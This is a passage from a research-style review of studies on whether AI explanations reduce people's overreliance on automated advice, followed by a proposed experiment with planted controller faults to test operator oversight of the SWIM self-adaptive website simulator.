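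This experiment shows that the same explanation leads to different behaviour depending on when people see it. It can't show whether the explanations themselves encouraged people to follow the AI, because every participant who received advice also received an explanation.

### When is checking worth the effort?

People don't accept everything that software proposes. For instance, they rarely send an automatic reply to an important e-mail from their boss. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats overreliance as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task, as when someone has to add up the calories of each ingredient to verify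 an estimate for a whole meal.

Five studies tested this idea on a total of 731 people, using mazes with four exits, only one of which was reachable. The AI was simulated and recommended the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a route to the recommended exit drawn on the maze. When the recommendation was wrong, the drawn route went through a wall.

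Drawing the route made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, or in mazes of 25 by 25, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Tracing a drawn route through a large maze is much quicker than finding one, while in a small maze both are easy.

The type of explanation also affected how many wrong exits people accepted. When the AI described the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people had to translate each step onto the maze, and they accepted as many wrong exits as people with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one. In the last study, people attached more financial value to explanations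 for harder mazes and to explanations that were easier to follow.

The conditions were favourable, though, because every wrong explanation contained visible proof that it was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed them this way so that uninformative explanations wouldn't confuse the results. The studies show that people will use an easy and reliable check, but not how often real explanations provide one.

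### The arithmetic of checking

The same reasoning applies to an operator who has to decide whether to look into a controller's change. Leaving aside needless vetoes, checking pays if:

chance that the change is wrong × share of errors that the check reveals × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose again that a missed error costs 20 points. The other numbers here are also invented:

| Situation | Chance of error | Errors revealed | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Worth it? |
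|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the raw measurements | 10% | 90% | 1.8 | 3 | No |
| Read an explanation that exposes most errors | 10% | 90% | 1.8 | 1 | Yes |
| Read an explanation that only restates the controller's reason | 10% | 20% | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| Read the good explanation of a more reliable controller | 1% | 90% | 0.18 | 1 | No |

In the third row, even short, clear explanations can fail because they reveal too little. The last row is harder for designers to address, because with the good explanation, checking every change is worthwhile only if more than about one in 18 is wrong. An operator who ignores the explanations of a very reliable controller may therefore be acting sensibly, and a better explanation won't change that unless it takes almost no effort to read. It would help more to point the operator to the few decisions where an error is likely or would have serious consequences.

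The calculation also assumes that whoever does the checking bears the loss. Usually the operator does the checking and the site's owner loses the money. If the operator feels only a tenth of the loss, the expected saving in the second row falls from 1.8 to 0.18, and the check no longer seems worthwhile. The 50-cent bonus in the maze study is a small-scale remedy for this problem.

An explanation may also change how likely people think an error is. If a fluent explanation leads an operator to believe that 4% of changes are wrong when the true figure is 10%, the expected benefit of checking appears to be 0.72 points instead of 1.8, and the operator skips a check that was worth making. This would account for the results of Bansal and colleagues, but it is an inference, because they didn't ask people how likely each recommendation was to be wrong. The maze experiments also show that this need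 not happen, since people accepted no more wrong exits with written directions than with no explanation.

### Can the person verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalize the point about effort, arguing that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to find but are quick to check. A reader can check a system's answer to a trivia question against a quotation from a trusted encyclopedia that contains the answer. Highlighting the words that most influenced a system's verdict describes how it reached the verdict, but doesn't let a reader check whether the verdict is right.

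In a comparison of 29 earlier results, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone in all five where the explanation allowed verification. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, showed a gain, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

The split is clean enough to be a little suspicious. Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and an explanation is easier to call verifiable once you know that it worked. They also say that verification is a matter of degree, which a table of ticks and crosses can't show. A stricter test would have people who don't know the results classify the explanations. The maze experiments come closer to such a test, because the experimenters changed how much effort verification took and kept the task the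 same.

A decision can also be right when its explanation is wrong. If an explanation draws a route through a wall, there might still be a legal route to the same exit. An operator who finds a mistake in a controller's reasoning could therefore veto a good change. In practice, though, people may be slow to reject the decision. According to earlier research summarised in a 2025 study of tutors, when advice is correct but its explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two and don't immediately doubt the advice.

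Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it describes how the system actually reached its decision. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. If a line on a maze leads to the exit, it doesn't matter whether the AI used that line. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. Each view fits a different part of an operator's job. An operator deciding whether to accept or veto one new server needs a statement they can check against the site, but to change the weights that will govern the next thousand decisions, they need to know what the controller is actually responding to.

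### Explanations written by language models

Language models can fluently explain almost anything, so the risk that a wrong explanation will persuade people is more pressing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a study in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response listed sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies.

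Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Show me the evidence* that the source links may have helped mainly by looking credible. They note that in earlier work of this kind, people clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. A SWIM dashboard with a link to the server logs could likewise reassure operators who never open the logs.

Warren and colleagues therefore gave participants access to the evidence. They asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. Participants could open each of the two documents behind a verdict with one click. They could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only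 the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Each person worked without AI, with GPT-4's verdict alone, and with written reasons, highlighted text or both added to the verdict. GPT-4's verdict was right in 16 of every 20 cases.

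The table compares the verdict alone with the verdict plus written explanations. The d′ and criterion values are calculated from the published averages.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tutors** | | | | |
| Verdict only | 66% | 21% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With written reasons | 75% | 16% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Online participants judging praise** | | | | |
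| Verdict only | 76% | 13% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| With written reasons | 80% | 12% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| **Fact-checking with evidence** | | | | |
| Verdict and certainty only | 36% | 27% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Verdict explained | 39% | 24% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Uncertainty explained | 32% | 29% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

In the tutoring task, written reasons significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while accuracy didn't change significantly. People objected less often to right and wrong verdicts alike, and were no better at telling them apart. They weren't just skimming, since they spent about 10 to 12 seconds on a case with written reasons, compared with 6 or 7 seconds with the verdict alone. Cases with the relevant words highlighted took as long, but highlighting had no significant effect on overreliance or underreliance. With only four wrong verdicts per condition, the exact percentages are uncertain.

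Tutors accepted wrong advice less often than the online participants, but they rejected right advice more often, and overall they were slightly less accurate (71% against 75%). Without AI, the two groups were about equally good at the task. The tutors' training had apparently made them more sceptical of the advice but no better at telling when it was wrong. They were 22 years old on average, so more experienced tutors might have done better.

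In the fact-checking experiment, the type of explanation made no significant difference to which advice people accepted, but people who read an explanation looked at less evidence. They opened 55–57% of the evidence documents, compared with 83% in the group without explanations. The paper's figures could also be read as the share of people who opened every document. People with explanations judged the verdicts about equally well, and a busy operator might value having less to read. But they were relying on the explanation's account of the evidence, and a model that misreads the evidence may misreport it too.

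Participants in this study accepted wrong advice much less often than those who judged praise, but the evidence isn't necessarily the reason. Everyone could open the documents, so there was no comparison group without access to them. In the first pilot sessions, people read the evidence and largely ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues responded by limiting participants to five minutes per claim and asking them whether to use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. "More research" is also an easier objection than a veto, because it doesn't commit the person to anything.

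### Averages across many experiments

Individual experiments differ widely, so *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, with 370 measured effects. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were better in creative tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI alone was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

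This is evidence against the idea that an operator will improve a strong controller merely by being present. It is weaker evidence about the value of oversight, because most accuracy scores count every mistake equally, and an operator can be worth having just for stopping a few serious errors. Averaging over all explanations could also hide a benefit from the few that make the advice easy to check. Testing this would require classifying the explanations in each experiment by how much they help people verify the advice.

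Raees and Papangelis report similarly mixed results in studies that measured appropriate reliance. Interventions, which included explanations and other interface changes, improved it in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. These counts don't account for the size of each effect or the number of participants.

Medical imaging studies have the advantage of testing people on tasks close to their own work. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviews, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap also showed which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another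 of the eight, 118 non-experts rated explanations that showed an altered image as easier to understand and more trustworthy than two other kinds, but the comparison didn't measure how many of the AI's errors they caught.

### What carries over to adaptation decisions?

The people in these experiments judged reviews, meals, mazes and scans. Supervising a controller differs from these tasks in at least four ways, and researchers have tested only some of those differences.

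**Operators often have no correct answer to check a decision against.** A line through a wall is wrong no matter who judges it, but whether SWIM should lower its dimmer depends on what the owner wants. In the robot and convoy experiments, people could compare the advice with something firm, either prices for their priorities or newer information from a commander.

We can only infer what happens when an explanation does not let the operator verify the decision. An operator can probably check the premises of an explanation more easily than its conclusion. For example, the operator can compare "requests have dropped by a third" with a log, but "nine servers can handle the rest" depends on a forecast. If the premises are true, the operator may trust the forecast more than it deserves. The verification account implies that designers should also give the operator a way to test the forecast, such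 as the response time when nine servers last handled similar traffic.

In the experiments, one answer had no effect on the next question, but in SWIM each accepted change alters the starting point for the next. Suppose the controller removes one server at a time until six of ten remain, and each explanation truthfully says that removing one more will save money and barely slow the site. An operator could check each step, find nothing to object to, and still end up with a site that can't handle the evening rush. None of the overreliance experiments here tested such a series, so it is a guess that explanations of single steps would hide the problem.

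The experiments also controlled the experiences that shape an operator's judgement. Chen and colleagues made the first five pieces of advice in every condition correct so that people wouldn't lose confidence in the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no feedback during the main test so that people's opinion of the AI would stay constant. In practice, an operator's opinion of the AI changes over time, and so does their skill. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI do tasks they could do themselves may lose the ability to do them. By the arithmetic above, checking would then take more effort every month, and the operator would do less of it.

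**Effects are delayed.** In the maze experiment, the exit stayed in place while a person checked an answer. A SWIM operator has 60 seconds before a new server comes into service. If half the damage is done by the time a check is complete, the saving from the good explanation in the table falls from 1.8 to 0.9 points, which is too little to make checking worthwhile. Delay also limits cognitive forcing. Making operators wait 30 seconds would use up half their time, and asking for their own decision first only works if the controller announces its choice in advance. Showing an explanation only on request takes no time from anyone who doesn't ask, but it relies on the operator to suspect a problem.

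Delay could help in one respect, because an operator who has the controller's forecast can reverse a change when the forecast turns out to be wrong. This check takes little effort and would suit changes that are easy to undo. Researchers would have to test whether operators return to check the outcome, since by then they have usually moved on to something else.

**The explanation may come from the same faulty model as the decision.** Researchers have tested this difference more directly than the other three. Explanations of a biased model's predictions did not significantly protect the clinicians. In the fact-checking experiment, the language model that gave a wrong verdict also wrote the argument for it, and Warren and colleagues kept the explanations consistent with the verdict. Some participants still reported spotting errors in the AI's logic, and others noticed contradictions with the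 documents. In the mazes, by contrast, the explanation showed every mistake.

It also matters whether the explanation or the decision is faulty. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which doctors chose insulin doses with an AI's recommendation and an explanation that the researchers had secretly scrambled. This separates the quality of the explanation from the quality of the advice, which helps show whether doctors believe any explanation they are given. A controller with a broken sensor produces the opposite problem, an explanation that perfectly fits a wrong decision.

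To catch a broken sensor, the operator needs a second measurement from outside the controller, such as load times reported by visitors' browsers, shown next to the explanation so the operator can compare the two at a glance. This recommendation is an inference from the maze experiments and from the documents that fact-checkers could open with one click. It hasn't been tested here on operators of adaptive software, who would have to keep making the comparison through weeks when the two numbers agree.

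## What would a study that tests oversight look like?

In *How do we Evaluate Self-adaptive Software Systems?*, Gerostathopoulos, Vogel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 126 full papers published between 2011 and 2020 at the main symposium on self-adaptive systems. They found 82 with experiments on software, of which only 28 clearly stated a research question or hypothesis. One question for an experiment on oversight is whether operators who see a controller's explanations stop more of its wrong decisions in time, without stopping more of its right ones. SWIM suits this question because an experimenter can make its controller fail on purpose without harming a real website.

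### Planting wrong decisions

To count the errors participants catch, the experimenter has to know which decisions are wrong. Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation*, put the website's goals in strict order. The average response time must stay within 0.75 seconds. Subject to that, the site should show as much optional content as possible, and only then save on servers. Participants who know this order never have to decide how much revenue a faster page is worth. Because SWIM runs are repeatable, the experimenter can try every alternative from the same starting point and see which scores best. When two options score almost the same, the decision should not count as right or wrong.

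One of the controllers that Moreno and colleagues tested, PLA (proactive latency-aware adaptation), forecasts traffic, predicts the response time for each option and picks the plan with the highest total score. The experimenter can break each part separately:

| Fault | How to plant it | Effect on the explanation | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal weights | Make the controller put saving servers ahead of optional content | True numbers, wrong trade-off | The owner's order of priorities |
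| Faulty sensor | Halve the response time that the controller reads | False response time, and false predictions based on it | Load times from visitors' browsers |
| Outdated model | Let the controller assume that a server starts in 60 seconds when it now takes 180 | Forecast too optimistic | The last server start in the log |

These faults are plausible. PLA needs a special rule to favour more servers when no option can meet the response time target. Without it, PLA could choose the fewest servers to save money and make the overload worse. In one run, PLA added a server too late, probably because its forecast missed a rapid rise in traffic. Planting faults also has a precedent. *mRUBiS* (2018) describes a simulator that injects faults into a software system, calculates how far its utility drops, and recalculates its utility after the adaptation software attempts a repair. In an oversight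 study, a person would make the repair.

The faulty controller should generate its own explanations by filling a fixed template with its own numbers. An experimenter who wrote them by hand would know which decisions were wrong and might unintentionally give hints.

Each fault should produce one wrong change and one wrong decision to change nothing. That makes six wrong decisions per participant.

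### Supervising the controller

According to SWIM's documentation, a run with an external controller takes 1 hour and 45 minutes in real time. If the controller decides once a minute, participants see 105 decisions, and the six wrong ones make up 5.7% of them. The controller acts by itself, but participants can veto a change, reverse it or order a different one. They answer messages at the same time, as in the convoy experiment.

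A new server takes a minute to start, so participants can cancel it before it has any effect. Removing a server takes effect at once, and undoing the removal takes a minute. If only vetoes made before a decision takes effect counted, every wrong removal would be a miss. A fairer measure would count an error as caught if the participant cancels, reverses or replaces the decision within a minute, with a separate score for the utility lost in the meantime.

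Each choice changes what the participant sees next, so participants would soon be judging different situations. The experimenter can reduce this by switching each fault on for a single decision and then letting the system behave correctly for several minutes, so everyone's site returns to a similar state. When Moreno and colleagues started PLA cold under steady traffic, it settled within five minutes in every scenario. Real traffic fluctuates, so the experimenter would need pilot runs to choose the gaps between faults, and should vary them so participants can't predict the next one.

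### Four groups

Everyone would see the controller's actions, SWIM's standard measurements, the browsers' load times, the log and the owner's priorities. Random assignment would decide what else they see:

- **Action only:** nothing more.
- **Raw data:** a table of the numbers behind the decision, including the forecast, the goal weights and the predicted results of the chosen action and the runner-up.
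- **Placebo:** the same table, plus a sentence with no information, such as "The controller removed a server because its calculation favoured removing a server."
- **Explanation:** the same table, plus a sentence about why the controller preferred its choice to the runner-up.

Comparing the explanation group with the action-only group gives the total benefit, as in the convoy experiment.

The raw-data group shows whether people benefit from the explanation or from having more numbers. The robot experiment had no such group. The nearest equivalent was the comparison group in the study by Bansal and colleagues, which saw the system's confidence. A raw-data group also answers the XRL-DINE developers' objection to control groups. If this group catches as many errors as the explanation group, a table of the data is enough for the operator.

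The study needs a placebo group because people may respond to the mere presence of a reason. In an older experiment at a library copying machine, 60% of people let a stranger go first when asked without a reason, and 93% did when the stranger added "because I have to make copies". *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment in which 30 people planned meals for a mother who disliked salad, using an app that recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten with empty explanations and four of the ten with real ones.

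The result is worrying for oversight because an app that recommends salad to somebody who dislikes it resembles a controller with the wrong goals. But a difference of none against four in groups of ten could be chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). The empty explanation also contained a claim, that the recommended meal would give the best result, so a placebo sentence for SWIM should not promise any benefit.

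Other studies disagree about the effect of placebo explanations. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert gave 37 school pupils maths exercises with real, empty or no explanations. Empty explanations didn't change trust significantly compared with none, while real ones raised it on a questionnaire with several parts. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether Eurovision songs were winners. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people doing an image classification task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty explanation might therefore make a SWIM operator more trusting or more suspicious, and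 the experimenter can't correct for the effect without measuring it.

Participants' expectations also matter. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, from the Finnish research centre FCAI, describes a study in which people did better merely because they believed an AI was helping them. All four groups should therefore hear the same introduction, and nobody should learn that another group has an extra feature.

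### Scoring

The experimenter would record the share of wrong decisions each person catches, the share of right decisions they needlessly stop, the time they take to act, and the utility the site loses. The first two give d′ and the criterion. Each person would see only six wrong decisions, which makes an individual d′ very rough, so the analysis should use a mixed-effects regression on all the answers, as Sukkerd and colleagues did.

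Average response times can make a group that catches only the obvious errors look fast, because nobody in it spends time on the difficult ones. The analysis should treat a missed error as one for which the participant ran out of time.

The utility score has to use the owner's goals, not the faulty controller's. In the formula by Moreno and colleagues, a period in which the site is too slow scores zero or less. A period in which it is fast enough earns revenue, and savings on servers count only if every response carries optional content. The experimenter can then replay the same traffic with no operator and with a correct controller:

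share of loss prevented = (utility with operator − utility without operator) ÷ (utility with correct controller − utility without operator)

If the three replays give, say, 4,300 with the operator, 4,000 without and 4,400 with a correct controller, the operator has prevented 75% of the loss. A negative result means the operator did more harm than good. Total utility alone would be too insensitive a measure. Moreno and colleagues compared PLA with a quite different controller in six scenarios, and their totals were always within 10% of each other, so six bad decisions in 105 might barely change the total.

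### How many people?

Suppose that participants without explanations catch 50% of wrong decisions, and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 65%. By convention, the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that is real (its power) and a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none. If each person judges one wrong decision, the number of people per group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

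Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.65 and p̄ is their average, 0.575. The result is (1.37 + 0.58)² ÷ 0.0225, or about 170.

Showing each person more wrong decisions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, showing each person m wrong decisions multiplies the number of answers needed by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.2. For 20 wrong decisions, the factor is 4.8, and the experiment needs 170 × 4.8 ÷ 20, or about 41 people per group. If the answers were independent, nine people per group would be enough.

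At a base rate of 5%, however, 20 wrong decisions mean 400 decisions per person. The table assumes one decision per minute, four groups and 90 minutes of training for everybody:

| Wrong decisions per person | All decisions per person | People per group | Participants' time in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 170 | 1,250 hours |
| 6 | 120 | 57 | 800 hours |
| 20 | 400 | 41 | 1,340 hours |
| 40 | 800 | 38 | 2,250 hours |

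Showing each person six wrong decisions, roughly what fits into one SWIM run, is close to the cheapest option. Adding more soon stops helping, because extra decisions provide information only about the people already in the study. Even with thousands of decisions per person, each group would need about 34 people.

The 57 people per group are enough for one main comparison, which should be between explanations and raw data. Comparing the explanation group with all three others, and correcting for the three tests, takes 76 per group. Testing whether explanations help with one kind of fault, such as faulty sensors, takes about 102 per group because each person sees only two faults of each kind. Just 13 per group would be enough if explanations raised the share of caught errors as much as they did for the robot routes, from 44% to 75%, but participants in that experiment knew that errors were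 common.

### What happens when errors are rare

The experimenter could save most of this time by making half the decisions wrong. Twenty wrong decisions would then take 40 minutes instead of almost seven hours, and the whole experiment would take about 355 hours instead of 1,340.

von Felten and colleagues made this trade in their experiment on disease screening. On test data, their two AI models were right 82% and 73% of the time, but participants saw each model give 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses. To show 30 wrong diagnoses at the models' natural error rates, they would have needed about 166 cases for one model and 112 for the other, instead of 60 each. The choice gave them enough errors to score, but their 46 participants met a much worse adviser than the models really were.

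People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established this, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in radiologists. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, when only about 1% of cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work.

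False alarms were also lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, though this difference was not significant. These rates give a criterion of about −0.3 in the laboratory and 0.2 in the clinic, so the radiologists needed more evidence in the clinic before reporting a cancer. Their d′ was also lower there (1.4 against 1.8), but with 50 cancers that could be chance. The two settings also differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues explain that they couldn't avoid this, because a clinic where half of the patients had cancer would have revealed the experiment, and a laboratory test with cancer in 1% of cases would have needed thousands of normal images.

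*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the criterion, rather than in d′, as the consistent finding in this research. A cheap experiment with many errors might therefore still give a fair estimate of whether explanations raise d′. But a radiologist has to look at the image, whereas an operator can ignore an explanation. If operators stop reading explanations because errors are rare, any gain in d′ that depends on reading them will disappear.

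In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues summarise, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each answer whether it was right. SWIM participants should therefore get the feedback a real operator gets, such as response times rising after a bad removal, without being told whether each answer was right.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. The main purpose of the screening experiment was to test class imbalance, which means that some outcomes are much rarer than others in an AI's training data. One of the two models had seen mostly cases of dengue fever and diagnosed it far too often. Both models were wrong equally often in the experiment, but participants treated them very differently:

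| | Balanced model | Dengue-prone model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 58% | 75% |

With the dengue-prone model, people rejected more of the bad advice but also nearly all of the good advice. Over time, they chose dengue more often before seeing any advice, so they seem to have picked up the model's bias toward dengue even though they distrusted its advice.

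If every planted fault on SWIM removed a server, participants could learn to object to removals and catch all the faults without reading an explanation. The faults should therefore include unnecessary additions, wrong dimmer settings and failures to act, and the correct decisions should include the same kinds of change. The experimenter should also compare the first half of each run with the second to check whether participants have started to think like the controller.

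### Ways around the conflict

As a compromise, the experimenter could first try several explanations on SWIM with half of the decisions wrong, then test only the successful ones with about 5% wrong. An explanation that doesn't help people who expect errors is unlikely to help people who don't. The second stage is still necessary because people may stop reading the explanations when errors are rare. Even 5% is probably too high for a controller that anyone would put into service, but at 1% it would take ten hours to get six wrong decisions.

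**Planting errors in live operation** would test operators under realistic conditions without taking them away from work. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make planted cases a routine quality check. Their system told radiologists that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Similarly, a live dashboard could announce a bad adaptation without sending it to the website.

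The pretence would be harder to keep up with software because removing a server affects everything that follows, whereas each mammogram is a separate case. A dashboard that showed a server removal that hadn't happened would soon have to display false measurements too, which could hide a real emergency. The dashboard would have to reveal the test within a minute or so, which limits live tests to errors that an operator can spot quickly. Tests of faulty sensors and slow mistakes would have to stay in the simulator.

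The drills might also make operators more alert, which would change the behavior being measured. However, the evidence that planted cases stop people from missing rare targets is weak. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the search for rare targets. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each image. Live drills are easier to justify for measuring oversight than for improving it.

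**Repeated sessions** would spread 400 decisions over about four SWIM runs on different days. This costs more per person but shows whether operators still read the explanations in the fourth week. People who find the task dull will drop out, and if more of them leave one group than another, the comparison becomes less reliable.

A study can use a small sample of experts if each operator works both with explanations and with raw data only. About 16 operators would be enough to detect the rise from 50% to 65% if each saw ten wrong decisions in each condition. Half should start with the explanations, to balance out any learning. The estimate of 16 assumes that explanations help every operator equally. If they help some and mislead others, 16 is too few.

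**Preregistration**, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, matters here because the experimenter makes many choices that could bias the result, such as the time limit for catching an error, the margin at which a decision counts as wrong, and whether to exclude people who fall asleep. Von Felten and colleagues registered their plan and calculated that they needed 34 people for the main test and 43 for another. They recruited 48 and kept 46. They later added an analysis of changes over time, disclosed the addition, and labelled those tests exploratory.

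### Cost, ethics and artificiality

At the $15 an hour that the convoy experiment paid, 800 hours of students' time would cost $12,000. Building and piloting the faulty controller would probably cost more. Professional operators are more expensive, and their employers have to find cover for them, so there is good reason to use students for the four-group comparison and keep operators for the smaller experiment.

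A study that plants errors has to deceive people about when the errors will come. Evans and colleagues dealt with this by getting written consent from all 14 radiologists and approval from the hospital's review board. The radiologists knew they were in a study but not which cases belonged to it. Operators would need the same protection and a promise that managers will see only group results, since a record of missed errors could get someone fired. Live tests also add a risk for people outside the study, because an operator who is busy vetoing a fake change may miss a real one. Withholding explanations from the comparison groups would be unfair only if explanations were already known to help.

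The simulated job would also be simpler than a real one. Owners rarely put their goals in strict order, and a real broken sensor stays broken, while the simulated one recovers after one decision. An operator who notices a lasting fault would also stop the controller, which the experiment doesn't reward. Participants would see the browsers' load times on the same screen as the explanation, while many operators would have to look for them. Apart from the brief fault, these simplifications make errors easier to catch, so if explanations made no difference here, they would be unlikely to do better on a messier job. A lasting fault gives operators many chances to notice it, and the experimenter could test it separately by leaving the sensor broken for the last 20 minutes of the run.
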